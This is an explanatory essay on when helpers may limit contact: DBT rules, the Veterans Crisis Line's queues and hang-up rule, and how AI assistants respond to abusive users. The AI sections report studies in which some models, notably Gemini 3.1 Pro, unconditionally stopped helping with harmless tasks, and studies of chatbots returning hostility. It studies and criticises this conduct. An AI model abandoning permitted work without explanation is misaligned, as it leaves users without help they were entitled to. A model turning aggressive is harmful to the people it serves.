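Most patients never test the limits. In one study that Chapman cites, fewer than half of patients with eating disorders called at all during 13 weeks of treatment, and the calls lasted about six minutes on average. In another, 51 adults with borderline personality disorder averaged 2.55 contacts a month over six months, but four of them made 56% of the calls, so the others averaged a little over one a month. As on crisis lines, a few people make most of the calls, so a strict rule for everyone would mainly restrict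 patients who were never a problem.

One of the only two fixed rules in standard dialectical behavior therapy is that a patient who misses four sessions in a row is out of therapy. The rule also protects patients, because even those who are unpleasant stay in therapy until they have missed four. It works poorly for patients who miss sessions because they are too depressed to get up. They still need help, so the therapist would have to offer them a way back or a referral to avoid abandoning them.

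### The 24-hour rule after self-harm

The other fixed rule, which is harder to defend, is that patients may not contact their therapist between sessions for 24 hours after harming themselves or attempting suicide. Someone unfamiliar with the treatment would probably call this abandonment, since the therapist becomes unavailable just after the patient has been in danger.

The main reason for the 24-hour rule is that a warm conversation after self-harm could reinforce it, just as extra time can reinforce suicide threats. Psychotherapy Academy's *The 24-hour rule in DBT* adds that phone coaching is meant to offer an alternative to self-harm, so it comes too late once the patient has already used self-harm to solve the problem.

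Chapman's evidence for the first rationale is indirect. He worked on a diary study in which 60 people who repeatedly injured themselves kept records for 14 days. Among those who said somebody knew about their self-injury, getting support afterward predicted further self-injury the next day. Support may have reinforced the behavior, but people having a terrible week probably also get more support and injure themselves more, and a diary study can't easily separate these explanations. The study also measured support in general rather than calls to a therapist.

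Contact after self-harm doesn't reward every patient. One of Chapman's patients complained for months about the rule limiting calls to him after self-harm. She found calling him embarrassing and was ashamed to ask for help, so a call might have felt to her like a punishment. When he said he was open to changing the rule, she told him she would rather he kept it. Chapman took this as a reason to stay with the standard treatment, though it is only one case, and the patient was right that the usual rationale for the rule did not fit her.

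Some clinicians think the rule is wrong for most adolescents because they may be less able to judge whether they need medical attention or to get it. The same worry applies to an adult who is drunk or badly injured. Chapman allows therapists to depart from the rule for good reasons. A therapist who does speak to the patient should be no warmer than usual, keep the call short and get to the point quickly. This keeps to the principle that self-harm should bring nothing extra, while letting the therapist find out whether the patient is safe.

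Whether the rule amounts to abandonment depends on what other help the patient has during those 24 hours. The therapy continues, and the patient can go to an emergency room or phone a crisis line. If the therapist has explained this beforehand and the patient can use those services, the rule is a limit rather than abandonment. If the patient lives far from a hospital and has had bad experiences with crisis lines, a brief safety check seems safer than silence, even if it might reinforce the behavior.

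A limit can also encourage the behavior it is supposed to reduce. The Carlat Report's *Using DBT Skills in Everyday Clinical Practice* describes what happens when hospital staff tell patients to use the call button only in emergencies. Some patients escalate, because an emergency is now the only way to see a nurse. The newsletter recommends short scheduled visits instead, roughly every hour. Patients who know when someone is coming next have less reason to create a crisis.

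### The Veterans Crisis Line's unit for complex callers

The Veterans Crisis Line has applied many of these ideas on a large scale. In 2017 it created a unit for "customers with complex needs," its term for people who call very often or who abuse, sexually harass, or threaten responders. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) describes how the unit works.

The process starts when a responder files a report about a caller. A review team of former responders examines the caller's past behavior on the line and decides whether to designate them a complex caller. If it does, the phone system alerts whoever answers that person's later calls, and the team chooses one or more of three measures.

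| Measure | What happens when the person calls | Required review | Reviewed on time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual protocol | The responder sees guidance written for that caller | Every 90 days | 81% |
| Routing | The call goes straight to the specialist unit | Every 90 days | 89% |
| Queue | The caller waits 10 or 30 minutes before reaching the unit | Every 7 days | 89% |

The last column covers October 2022 to May 2024. Allowing two extra days for weekends and holidays raises all three figures to 97% or 98%, so the team was generally keeping up with its reviews.

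An individual protocol hardly restricts the caller. It resembles the care plans that Mishara and Côté recommend, and it should get the caller a similar response from every responder. Routing callers to the unit doesn't reduce their access either, as long as the unit answers. It may improve the service, because unit responders take a 32-hour course that covers ways to help callers rely less on the line.

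The queue is the most severe measure. While callers wait, they hear a recorded "caring message" explaining why they are waiting, how to change their behavior so that the team removes them from the queue, and what to do in a crisis. Even the shorter queue is about 65 times as long as the average wait for other callers whose calls were answered, which was about nine seconds. The line may not queue anyone it has flagged as at high risk of suicide or assessed as a danger to themselves or others.

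That exclusion does a lot to keep the queue from being abandonment, as does the fact that the caller eventually gets through. Someone in the queue could also reach the general line, where centers may not block anyone, by hanging up and dialing 988 again without pressing 1. But they would have to know this, and phone menus are harder to work out in a crisis.

The weakness is that risk changes faster than the team can review it. A man who was safe at Monday's review may lose his job on Wednesday and call that night. He will wait in the queue with everyone else because the team's information about him is two days old, and he may hang up before anyone speaks to him.

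The queue is also a crude way to change behavior. The person has to wait before every call, including polite ones, and good behavior is rewarded only when the team next reviews the case. Because the line can't queue people it has assessed as at risk, a caller may also learn that saying he is suicidal gets him out of the queue, which is the same problem as with the emergency-only call button. The line has to accept some false claims because queuing suicidal people would be far worse. A responder could reduce the problem by rewarding calm calls at once, for instance by asking the team for an early review.

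Hospital patients under a restriction order can appeal, but callers don't seem to have a comparable appeal. The review team's independence has also been disputed. Combs (2025), in *Written Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Veterans Affairs*, says that the original team drew people from across the organization, and that in 2022 managers disbanded it and set up a new one under the specialist unit itself. Combs was the line's lead auditor until August 2023 and advised against the change. He believes the line's leaders came to care only about reducing disruption. He was an insider, but he also left in protest at how they ran the line.

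### Redirect once, then disconnect

Since December 2024, the line has had a separate rule for abusive callers on its main phone line who are not routed directly to the unit. The responder tries once to redirect the caller's behavior and hangs up if that fails. But if responders have identified a risk that the caller will harm themselves or someone else, they must stay on the line until they have reduced the risk.

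Responders must ask frequent callers and pranksters about suicide and homicide first, as they would anyone else, but they don't need to complete a full assessment with sexually inappropriate or otherwise abusive callers. A responder can therefore hang up on an abusive caller who is in danger without breaking the rule, because nobody has identified the risk.

Suppose a veteran calls drunk at one in the morning and tells the responder she is useless. She asks him to stop so that she can help. He swears at her, and she hangs up. He wanted to die, but he hadn't said so and she hadn't asked. Combs raises this objection, pointing out that a caller has to state or confirm the danger before the responder decides to hang up.

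The rule also favors the wrong callers. A man who calls repeatedly for sexual gratification can learn that mentioning suicide keeps the responder on the line. The drunk veteran, who may be calling for the first time, doesn't know he has to mention it.

Responders sometimes miss danger even when they are supposed to do a full assessment. In fiscal year 2024, the line's quality monitors judged that responders had not adequately covered suicidal plans and intent in 19% of the contacts rated on that standard. This figure is rough; Combs reports that monitors' ratings in 2022 and 2023 were often unreliable. A responder trying to get off the phone with someone abusive is likely to miss more.

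The old rule had problems too. Responders had to redirect an abusive caller twice and then transfer him to the specialist unit. According to officials, responders seldom used the transfer, few callers stayed on the line while it went through, and responders were burning out. Responders made 5,232 such transfers in four years. Combs adds that a transferred caller could be left on hold, and if he gave up, the line's staff didn't know what had happened to him. So the old rule often ended in a disconnection as well, after the responder had endured more abuse.

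A better rule would keep the single redirection and add one direct question about suicide before the responder hangs up. She might say, "I'm going to end this call if you keep insulting me. Before I do, are you thinking about killing yourself?" Some responders may do this already, since the policy only excuses them from the full assessment. Abusive callers might say yes just to keep her talking, but those who know that trick can already use it without being asked. The extra time would mostly go to people the current rule misses, those who would not have brought up suicide themselves.

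### What the program achieved

The unit serves a small group of callers who make a large share of the line's calls. Podlogar, Carolina and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Complex Needs of Customers Who Contact the Veterans Crisis Line*, studied 1,096 callers whom the program had identified by December 2020. At the group's peak that year, they accounted for 0.4% of phone numbers and 22.1% of calls, or about 70 times as many calls per number as everyone else.

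After the program began, the average number of calls per person fell significantly each year among high-frequency callers. It did not change among complex callers who phoned less often, such as some who were abusive. The fall is encouraging for managers, but it is weak evidence that the program worked, because frequent calling often subsides by itself. The line also identifies callers by phone number, so someone who switched phones to avoid a queue would appear to be calling less.

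The number of calls also can't show whether callers became less abusive, which was half the reason for creating the unit. If an abusive man who phones twice a year became polite, that would be a good result, but the number of calls would not change.

The program has also struggled to find enough trained staff. Until March 2024, unanswered calls for the unit passed to the main line after three minutes. The line then began passing them on immediately. By September, main-line responders had answered more than 6,000 of these calls, about a quarter as many as the unit answered over the same months. They were answering them at roughly two and a half times the monthly rate of the previous three and a half years. As of March 2025, 84% of main-line responders had not taken the unit's training.

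Between March and September 2024, the change cut the average wait from 16 seconds to 8, not counting time in a queue, and the number of callers who hung up before anyone answered from 867 to 126. For a caller in danger, an untrained responder is much better than none. But GAO criticized the line for making the change without checking whether untrained responders handled these calls as well as trained ones. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes a description of such cases as "difficult and psychologically damaging" for untrained responders.

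GAO's survey of responders suggests that assigning the hardest callers to a small specialist unit need not wear out the people who work in it. When asked about their work in the unit, 48% said they felt burned out, compared with 52% of all responders asked about the main line. In the unit, 55% said they had enough time to recover between calls, compared with 36% on the main line. Only 77 people answered the questions about the unit, and they may be unusually resilient. Barely half of the line's responders completed the survey.

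### What has changed since the 2025 audit

The line has since made the comparison and told auditors in January 2026 that unit responders may get better quality ratings than main-line responders, partly because of their training. GAO reports that the number of trained unit responders rose from 119 in July 2024 to 245 in February 2026. The line also reviewed every caller it was routing or queuing and found that staff needed to document these decisions better. Since October 1, 2025, a supervisor has had to review and agree to each decision to route or queue a caller. This partly addresses Combs's complaint about oversight, though the supervisors work for the same organization.

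Another gap was still open at the time of that update. In July 2024, the line withdrew its procedure for telling callers or their families when its own mistakes had created a serious risk of harm. Officials had concluded that the VA's disclosure policy did not cover the line, because it is a nonclinical service and its responders are not clinicians. As a result, a family may never learn that a responder hung up on a suicidal relative. If nobody outside the line finds out about such cases, the line is under little pressure to fix the rule that allowed them.

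A second audit, from late 2026, concerns what happens after the first contact. Kime (2026), in *VA should improve crisis line response, follow-up, watchdog says*, reports that responders in some places struggle to arrange an emergency response because local services are inadequate. GAO's *Helping Veterans in Crisis is More than Just Taking the Initial Call* (2026) also raises concerns about care after a call, chat or text ends. Crisis lines commonly tell the people they turn away to call 911, but where an ambulance may take an hour to come, that advice protects them less than staff might assume.

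### Conditions for a limit

A helper who restricts someone's access should be able to meet five conditions:

1. **Someone has asked about immediate danger.** It isn't enough that the person hasn't mentioned any. Where a limit applies automatically, as with a queue, there has to be a quick way for the person to say that things have changed and reach a human.
2. **The person can get the help they still need in some other way.** It has to be open at that hour, and the person has to be able to reach and use it. Another clinic counts if the patient can travel there. When an AI assistant ends a conversation, the option of starting a new one may count too, if the user knows about it.
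3. **The person knows the limit, the reason for it and where else to go.** A helper should explain this in advance where possible and otherwise before ending the contact.
4. **The limit goes no further than the behavior requires.** If a man harasses female staff, the clinic can assign him a male nurse without cutting his appointments.
5. **The limit ends, or someone reviews it on a schedule.** The more it restricts access, the sooner the review should come, as with the crisis line's weekly review of queues.

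The first two matter most, because a limit that fails either of them can leave a person in danger with nobody to help, however politely the helper explains it. A limit that fails only the fourth is unfair, but the person can still get help. The third and fifth fall in between, because people can't use a route to help that they don't know about, and a route that used to work may have closed.

Some people refuse every alternative and insist on the one helper they have been mistreating. A helper who has offered another workable source of help has not abandoned someone who simply doesn't want it. But a person who is very drunk or psychotic may be unable to use help that would work for others. The helper then has to do more than name it, for example by staying on the line until the other service answers.

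## How AI assistants respond to abuse

An AI assistant facing insults can tolerate them, object and carry on with the task, stop work but let the user resume later, or end the conversation. Researchers now know fairly precisely which of these current models do, but much less about how each response affects the user.

### How often people abuse chatbots

Early estimates of how often users abuse assistants vary widely and come mostly from voice assistants and simple chatbots. For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) searched 600,000 conversations with US customers for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5% of the material, most of it sexually explicit. Earlier work they cite gave figures of 11% and 30%. Stanford AI Lab later estimated more than 10% for its own chatbot, but it counted any conversation with profanity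 or overtly offensive language, and people also swear without attacking anyone.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, show that the measured rate of mistreatment depends heavily on how it is defined. They analyzed 777,453 English conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. A list of hostile phrases and an automatic content filter together flagged 5.0% of users' messages, but the filter mostly caught people asking for offensive text rather than attacking the model. After narrowing the categories and correcting for errors in samples, they estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant. This figure still includes jailbreaking and pressure for sexual content, which made up about half of the genuine cases that the phrase list caught.

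The 0.90% could be too high or too low. Most of the conversations come from a site where people test and compare models, so they probably contain more provocation than ordinary use. But when a researcher read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, four were mistreatment in the broad sense. Twenty-nine messages are too few to estimate a rate, but the detectors miss a lot.

Across models, the share of conversations with harassing messages ranged from 0.5% to 7.2%. Most of that gap was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it mainly reflects who chose to talk to each model.

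Jailbreaking and aggressive demands were most common in the opening message, while insults and threats became more common later. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, a phrase list flagged insults or threats in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. This looks like growing frustration, although the list was unreliable at identifying real insults.

Some people who abuse chatbots have been bullied themselves. *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?* (Pál, Zsido and Basler, 2026) surveyed 289 people, mostly young women, in late 2024. Those who had both bullied others and been bullied reported the most abusive behavior toward chatbots, and a history of bullying others did not explain this by itself. The survey can't show what caused the behavior, but it is a reason not to assume that an abusive user is simply a bully enjoying an easy target.

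### Early experiments, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, commercial voice assistants mostly responded to sexual harassment by playing along, joking or saying they didn't understand. Alexa politely refused only 2% of the time. Cercas Curry and Rieser tried 109 typical harassing remarks on 17 chatbots, then asked crowd workers whether the replies would be acceptable in a workplace. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusal scored highest, with an average of 0.48, followed by giving no answer at 0.45. Flirting and insulting the user back tied for lowest at 0.34.

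The crowd workers were onlookers, so their ratings show which replies seem polite but not which ones stop abuse. The differences in ratings were also small and depended on who was judging. For instance, people aged 45 and over strongly disliked jokes as a response to harassment.

Around 2020, chatbot designers often used a classifier to detect unsafe messages. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju et al., 2020) describes two ways to respond to a detected message, either with a stock noncommittal reply or with a sudden change of subject. A Stanford team tested similar replies on real users through the Alexa Prize, an Amazon contest in which people with an Alexa device could chat with university teams' bots.

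Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) reported the first results in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) then ran a larger trial with 13,276 offensive conversations, described in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. Both teams measured how often users who had said something offensive did so again in the same conversation.

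| Bot's reply to the first offense | Offended again, first trial (Paranjape and colleagues) | Offended again, larger trial (Li and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politely avoid the subject | 55% | 92% |
| Avoid it and use the person's name | 39% | 94% |
| Avoid it and raise a new topic | 58% | 47% |
| Avoid it, use the name and raise a new topic | 35% | 41% |
| Object and raise a new topic | 57% | 47% |
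| Empathize and raise a new topic | 46% | 43% |
| Ask why the person said it | 52% | 95% |

The two trials had conflicting results. In the first, using the person's name helped, but changing the topic alone did not. In the second, changing the topic halved repeat offenses, and using the name helped only when combined with a topic change. The rate for plain avoidance also rose from 55% to 92% between the trials, too large a change to be due to chance. The trials must have differed in how they detected offenses or in who was talking.

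The larger trial deserves more weight, and its main result makes sense. Users who hear only "I'd rather not talk about that" can respond only to the refusal, and most of them offended again immediately. Also asking about their favorite musician gives them something else to talk about. The benefit of using the user's name is less certain because the bot could do so only with people who had given it, and they may have been friendlier to begin with.

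In a study by Li and colleagues, objecting did no measurable harm. Users offended again 47% of the time whether the bot called their remark inappropriate or politely avoided it, as long as it then raised a new topic. Of the responses tested in these trials, this is the closest to the redirection crisis lines use, though the bot steered people toward music rather than help. Because more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, the researchers also worried that an assistant with a female voice might reinforce the idea that women will let abuse pass. If objecting does no harm, a bot can avoid that problem by saying that the remark was unacceptable.

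### Eight models under repeated abuse

The Alexa bots were there to chat, so they could change the subject without much inconvenience to the user. But someone who has asked for help with a spreadsheet doesn't want to discuss music. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an abusive user has a harmless task to finish.

The study used eight scripts covering coding, factual questions, planning and writing. Each script has five user messages that keep the same task but escalate from a neutral request to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and then sustained abuse. The study ran each script three times in English and three times in Chinese on each of eight models, for 48 conversations per model. Eight more conversations per model repeated the frustration without personal insults. This produced 448 conversations and 2,240 replies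 in total.

Three other language models answered several yes-or-no questions about every reply, and the majority answer to each question was used. The judges saw only the reply and the message before it, and were not told which model had written the reply. The results use five measures, which the table illustrates with invented replies to an abusive user whose spreadsheet shows the wrong total.

| Measure | What counts | Invented reply |
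| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard disengagement | An unconditional statement that the assistant won't continue, with no route back | "I'm done here. Goodbye." |
| Soft withdrawal | Any step back short of that | "Let's stop for now. We can pick this up in a new chat." |
| Continued availability | An explicit offer or sign that help remains open | "I'm still happy to sort out that total with you." |
| Task-related work | Substantive content in the current reply | "Your formula stops at row 40. Extend it to row 60." |
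| Boundary setting | An explicit response to the user's tone or treatment | "Please stop calling me names." |

A reply can't count as both hard disengagement and soft withdrawal, but the other three measures can overlap. For example, the reply "Please stop calling me names. Your formula stops at row 40" both sets a boundary and does task-related work. "I'll carry on if you stop insulting me" is not hard disengagement because it gives the user a way to resume.

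The models differed greatly by the fifth message. Each figure below is a number of replies out of 48.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Available | Task-related work | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
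| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro announced an unconditional end to half of its conversations, typically in a sentence or two that didn't mention the abuse. A user who gets such a reply may not know why the help stopped or how to get it back. GPT-5.5 never disengaged this way, but GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, did so in nearly a third of its conversations.

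The gap between the models is too large to be chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. Zero out of 48 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and the 48 conversations are variations on only eight scripts. Agreement between the automated judges and human coders, measured for six of the models, was 0.84 on hard disengagement but only 0.64 to 0.68 on soft withdrawal, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Fable 5's count of 42 soft withdrawals is therefore less reliable than its count of zero hard disengagements.

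No model resorted to hard disengagement in its first three replies. There were four cases in the fourth reply and 62 in the fifth. Personal insults seem to matter more than frustration alone. On the two scripts that allow a comparison, 11 of 96 abusive conversations ended in hard disengagement, against 1 of 64 in which the user was only frustrated. The two sets of messages also differed in other ways, so the insults may not explain the whole gap. Language made little difference overall, with 30 cases in English and 32 in Chinese.

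A conversation can continue after a model announces that it is over. The researchers sent the fifth message regardless of how the model had replied to the fourth. In four conversations, the model had already announced an end, and it repeated the announcement in only one of the four. A model that says goodbye and then answers the next insult gives the user the kind of mixed message that the British Red Cross warns helpline workers about.

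### Why "available" and "still helping" come apart

Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 each said they were available in all 48 of their final replies, but Claude Fable 5 did task-related work in only seven, while Grok 4.5 did so in 44. A measure that recorded only whether the assistant stayed in the conversation would score the two models the same.

An assistant can offer to help an abusive user without doing any work on the task. For example, it can answer each insult with "I'm here when you're ready" and never fix the error in the user's spreadsheet. It may also correct the formula without offering further help. Guey and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both availability and task-related work.

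An assistant may score low for task-related work because it solved the problem in its first reply and had little left to do by the fifth message except ask what was still wrong, rather than because it withheld help. The judges couldn't tell which, because they didn't see the earlier replies. But all eight models received the same scripts, and Grok 4.5 nearly always found something to contribute, though it may have been repeating itself or giving wrong answers, since nobody graded the quality of the work.

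Whether a technical answer or an open invitation to return matters more depends on what the person needs. Someone with a deadline needs the formula fixed, and an invitation is little use to them. Someone who is upset and has lost track of what they were asking may get more from a calm sign that they can come back than from a fifth technical answer.

### What the scripts leave out

The abuse in the experiment was scripted, so the next insult came regardless of what the assistant said, whereas a real user might apologize after an objection or get angrier. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to abuse, but not how their responses affect people. None of the scripts involved a user at risk, so a model that left a conversation with an abusive programmer might still keep talking to an abusive person who mentioned suicide.

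The researchers also gave the models no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company normally adds when it builds a product on a model. These instructions could make the same model more or less patient. The replies don't show whether an app would have closed the chat.

At least five of the eight models are no longer their makers' newest. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google Gemini 4. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed so much that the July 2026 figures are a poor guide to how the newer models behave. The distinctions between the five measures should stay useful for longer than the figures.

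### Whether a response changes what people do next

Users seem to respond badly to apologies. In the 2023 conversations that Zeng and colleagues analyzed, the phrase list flagged 3.2% of users' next messages as hostile after the assistant had apologized, compared with 1.7% otherwise. Refusals were similarly associated with hostility. Apologies may not cause all of the difference, because an assistant apologizes when a conversation is already going wrong, and users who have just been hostile tend to stay hostile. Accounting for the user's previous message weakened the link considerably but did not remove it.

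If apologies do provoke people, it is probably because many of them are empty. In 57% of a sample of genuine apologies, the assistant did nothing about the problem. A user who has heard "sorry" three times and still has the wrong total has reason to be annoyed. Zeng and colleagues suggest improving the answer instead of apologizing again, which is good advice even if apologies turn out to be harmless. They want an experiment that varies the assistant's reply to test whether apologies provoke people.

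Longer-term change looks harder to achieve. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with seven Reddit communities to recruit people whose comments moderators had removed as toxic. Of the 893 who took part, some talked with a chatbot designed to make them reconsider, using stories, community norms or questions about their own behavior, while a control group had no conversation. About a fifth of participants showed some self-reflection, and some expressed remorse. But the researchers found no significant change in toxic behavior over the next month compared with the control group.

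These people had abused other people rather than a chatbot, and only 12% of those invited responded, so the result may not apply directly to chatbot users. Still, if a whole conversation about someone's behavior doesn't measurably change it, one sentence of objection from an assistant probably won't either. An assistant should object mainly to make clear what is acceptable in the conversation.

How people treat an assistant might also affect how they treat other people. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) told participants to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while working with it. Participants then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a safety-related test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. However, the researchers report no such difference between blame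 and neutrality, so praise may have made people kinder rather than blame making them crueler. The participants were also following instructions rather than choosing to be abusive.

Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, doubt that assistants should scold anyone. They argue that there is little evidence that abuse of an assistant carries over into real life, that some insults are playful, and that users who feel controlled may rebel. The Stanford trial is some evidence against the last point, because a brief objection did not increase repeat offenses. The trial did not test a lecture about sexism, which might increase them. Lima and Morisseau also accept that an assistant's reaction can make abuse seem normal, particularly when other people are listening.

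An assistant can also encourage rudeness by rewarding it. In Bernays and colleagues' experiment, human raters scored ChatGPT's improvements to its drafts 3.5 out of 5 when users were angry and 2.8 when they were neutral. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports a Penn State study in which ruder prompts produced better results on 50 multiple-choice questions. Both experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In the first experiment, praise worked at least as well as anger, scoring 3.7, so users had no practical need to be unpleasant, though someone who gets a better draft after shouting may not know that.

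### Five responses compared

Some chatbots respond to abuse by joining in. *Illusions of Intimacy*, a study of companion chatbots, found that users started most of the harmful talk, but the chatbots' messages scored about as high for harassment as the users' own. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes research in which ChatGPT 4.0 could become more aggressive when given real hostile exchanges. Joining in doesn't help with the task or calm the user, and it abandons the norm of respect. The realistic choices are the five below.

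| Response | The task | The user | The norm of respect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the abuse and keep working | Continues | Gets help without friction | Goes unstated |
| Redirect: name the abuse and steer back to the help on offer | Resumes when the user answers | Has an easy next step | Is stated |
| Object and continue | Continues in the same reply | Gets help and knows what was wrong | Is stated, but help doesn't depend on it |
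| Pause | Stops until the user returns | Has to make the next move | Has a consequence, if the assistant explains the pause |
| Leave | Ends | Loses this source of help | Has a stronger consequence, but only if the user knows the reason |

Ignoring a single outburst is usually fine, since the user may only be venting about an error the assistant made. If the abuse is repeated, silence starts to look like acceptance. The best default then seems to be to object and keep working, as long as there is work left to do. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 show that models can do this. The totals imply that at least 26 of GPT-5.5's 48 final replies and 32 of Grok 4.5's both set a boundary and did task-related work.

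The objection to this default is that users get everything they want however they behave. That would be a serious flaw in a policy for human helpers, but an AI assistant doesn't tire and rarely keeps anyone else waiting, so it has less reason to make its help depend on good manners. Possible harm to the AI is a separate argument against the default, and is one of Anthropic's reasons for letting some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

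Redirection works better when the assistant doesn't know what to do next. If the user writes "still wrong, you useless thing," another attempt would be a guess, so asking which part is wrong is more likely to help. Pausing makes sense once the user sends only insults. Even then, the assistant should say what it objects to and tell the user they can resume by saying what they need next.

Suppose a man asks for help writing to his landlord, who is threatening to evict him. The first drafts miss the point, and by his fifth message he is calling the assistant worthless garbage. The assistant could reply, "I won't respond to the insults. You said the repairs were never done, so I've moved that to the top and added the dates you gave me," followed by the new draft. He then has a letter he can send tonight and has been told that the insults are unwelcome.

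If the assistant pauses instead, the user can get the letter by sending one civil sentence. That is easy for someone who is merely rude, but it may be too much for someone who is frightened or drunk, or who already believes nobody will help. Ending the chat without an explanation is worse still, because the user may not realize he can open a new one and ask again.

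## Whether an AI assistant should end an abusive conversation

An AI assistant can say that a conversation is over, as several did in Guey and colleagues' scripted tests, but it can close the chat only if the company has built that feature into its product. Anthropic added this feature to Claude in August 2025.

### How Claude's feature works

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) introduced the ability to end conversations for two models in the company's consumer chat apps. Claude may end a chat as a last resort, when several attempts at redirection have failed and a productive conversation no longer seems possible. It may also do so if the user explicitly asks.

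After the assistant closes a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but their other chats stay open and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic kept this option so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them.

Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. The instructions for Claude's chat-ending tool seem to go further. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) summarizes a version that a user posted online in July 2025. It barred Claude from ending a chat in any case of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm. Claude also had to give an explicit warning first, and a user who asked to end the chat had to confirm that they understood this was permanent.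 The broader exception is better because a helper often can't tell whether a risk is imminent until it has asked.

Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a writer tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat, but it kept responding. That was a single attempt, and there is little other evidence. According to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, the company had published no figures on how often Claude ends chats. Without them, outsiders can't check whether Claude follows the exception for people at risk.

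### Company rules on abusive users

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has also barred users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, a rule it announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Goa reports that Anthropic means the rule only for extreme cases in which someone is repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose." Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing are exempt. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, Claude may end conversations that break the rule on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

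Claude has to judge a user's motives to apply the words "no discernible purpose", and clinicians judge motives badly even with patients they know. Someone who is cruel to a chatbot for hours may be amusing himself, or may be in a state he couldn't explain to anyone, and neither is easy to discern from the text.

*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) describes ending the chat as the main way of enforcing the rule and notes that the rule does not explicitly mention bans. But the general terms of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) let the company suspend or terminate access for anyone it suspects of a violation, and a suspended user can't open a new chat. If Anthropic ever suspends people for cruelty, it should first check for signs that they are in danger.

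Anthropic's guidance to Claude is gentler in tone. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, says that Claude should be able to "set appropriate boundaries in interactions it finds distressing" and should feel free to rebuff attempts to manipulate it or undermine its sense of self. Anthropic lists the ability to end abusive chats among the steps it has taken partly for Claude's wellbeing.

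OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that its models are supposed to rank instructions by authority, with hard safety boundaries above any user request. This ranking determines how a model should respond when an abusive user demands help making a bomb, but not how much abuse it should tolerate while fixing a spreadsheet. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and none of the changes it named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerned abusive users.

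Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations in 2023, before Claude could. It was instructed to stop responding when there was confrontation or tension with the user. Ensign and colleagues report complaints that it did so too often, and think Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial output. They also describe Auren, a paid app for personal growth that runs on Claude. Its model can block a user permanently or for a period it chooses, though permanent blocks have usually followed abuse or serious violations of the terms. An app that invites people to confide in it should be especially reluctant to block them permanently, since they can't come back.

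### The welfare argument

Anthropic's main reason for the feature is that abuse might be bad for the model. The argument needs four premises:

1. A model such as Claude may have experiences or interests that matter morally.
2. If it does, sustained abuse may harm it.
3. Letting the model leave costs users very little.
4. People should take cheap precautions against harms that may be serious.

On the first premise, Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain." Goa cites Claude Opus 4.6, which put the probability that it is conscious at 15–20%, and Kyle Fish, who works on the question at Anthropic and said 15% in 2025. Nobody can check either estimate. The two also should not count as independent agreement, because a model learns from what people have written about AI consciousness and its developer trains it on how to talk about itself.

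The second premise needs its own evidence, because a conscious model might not mind insults. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the model and found that it strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations. The harmful requests Anthropic cited were for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable terrorism. These behaviors mostly appeared when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after repeated refusals. The findings are better evidence that Claude avoids certain tasks than that insults bother it.

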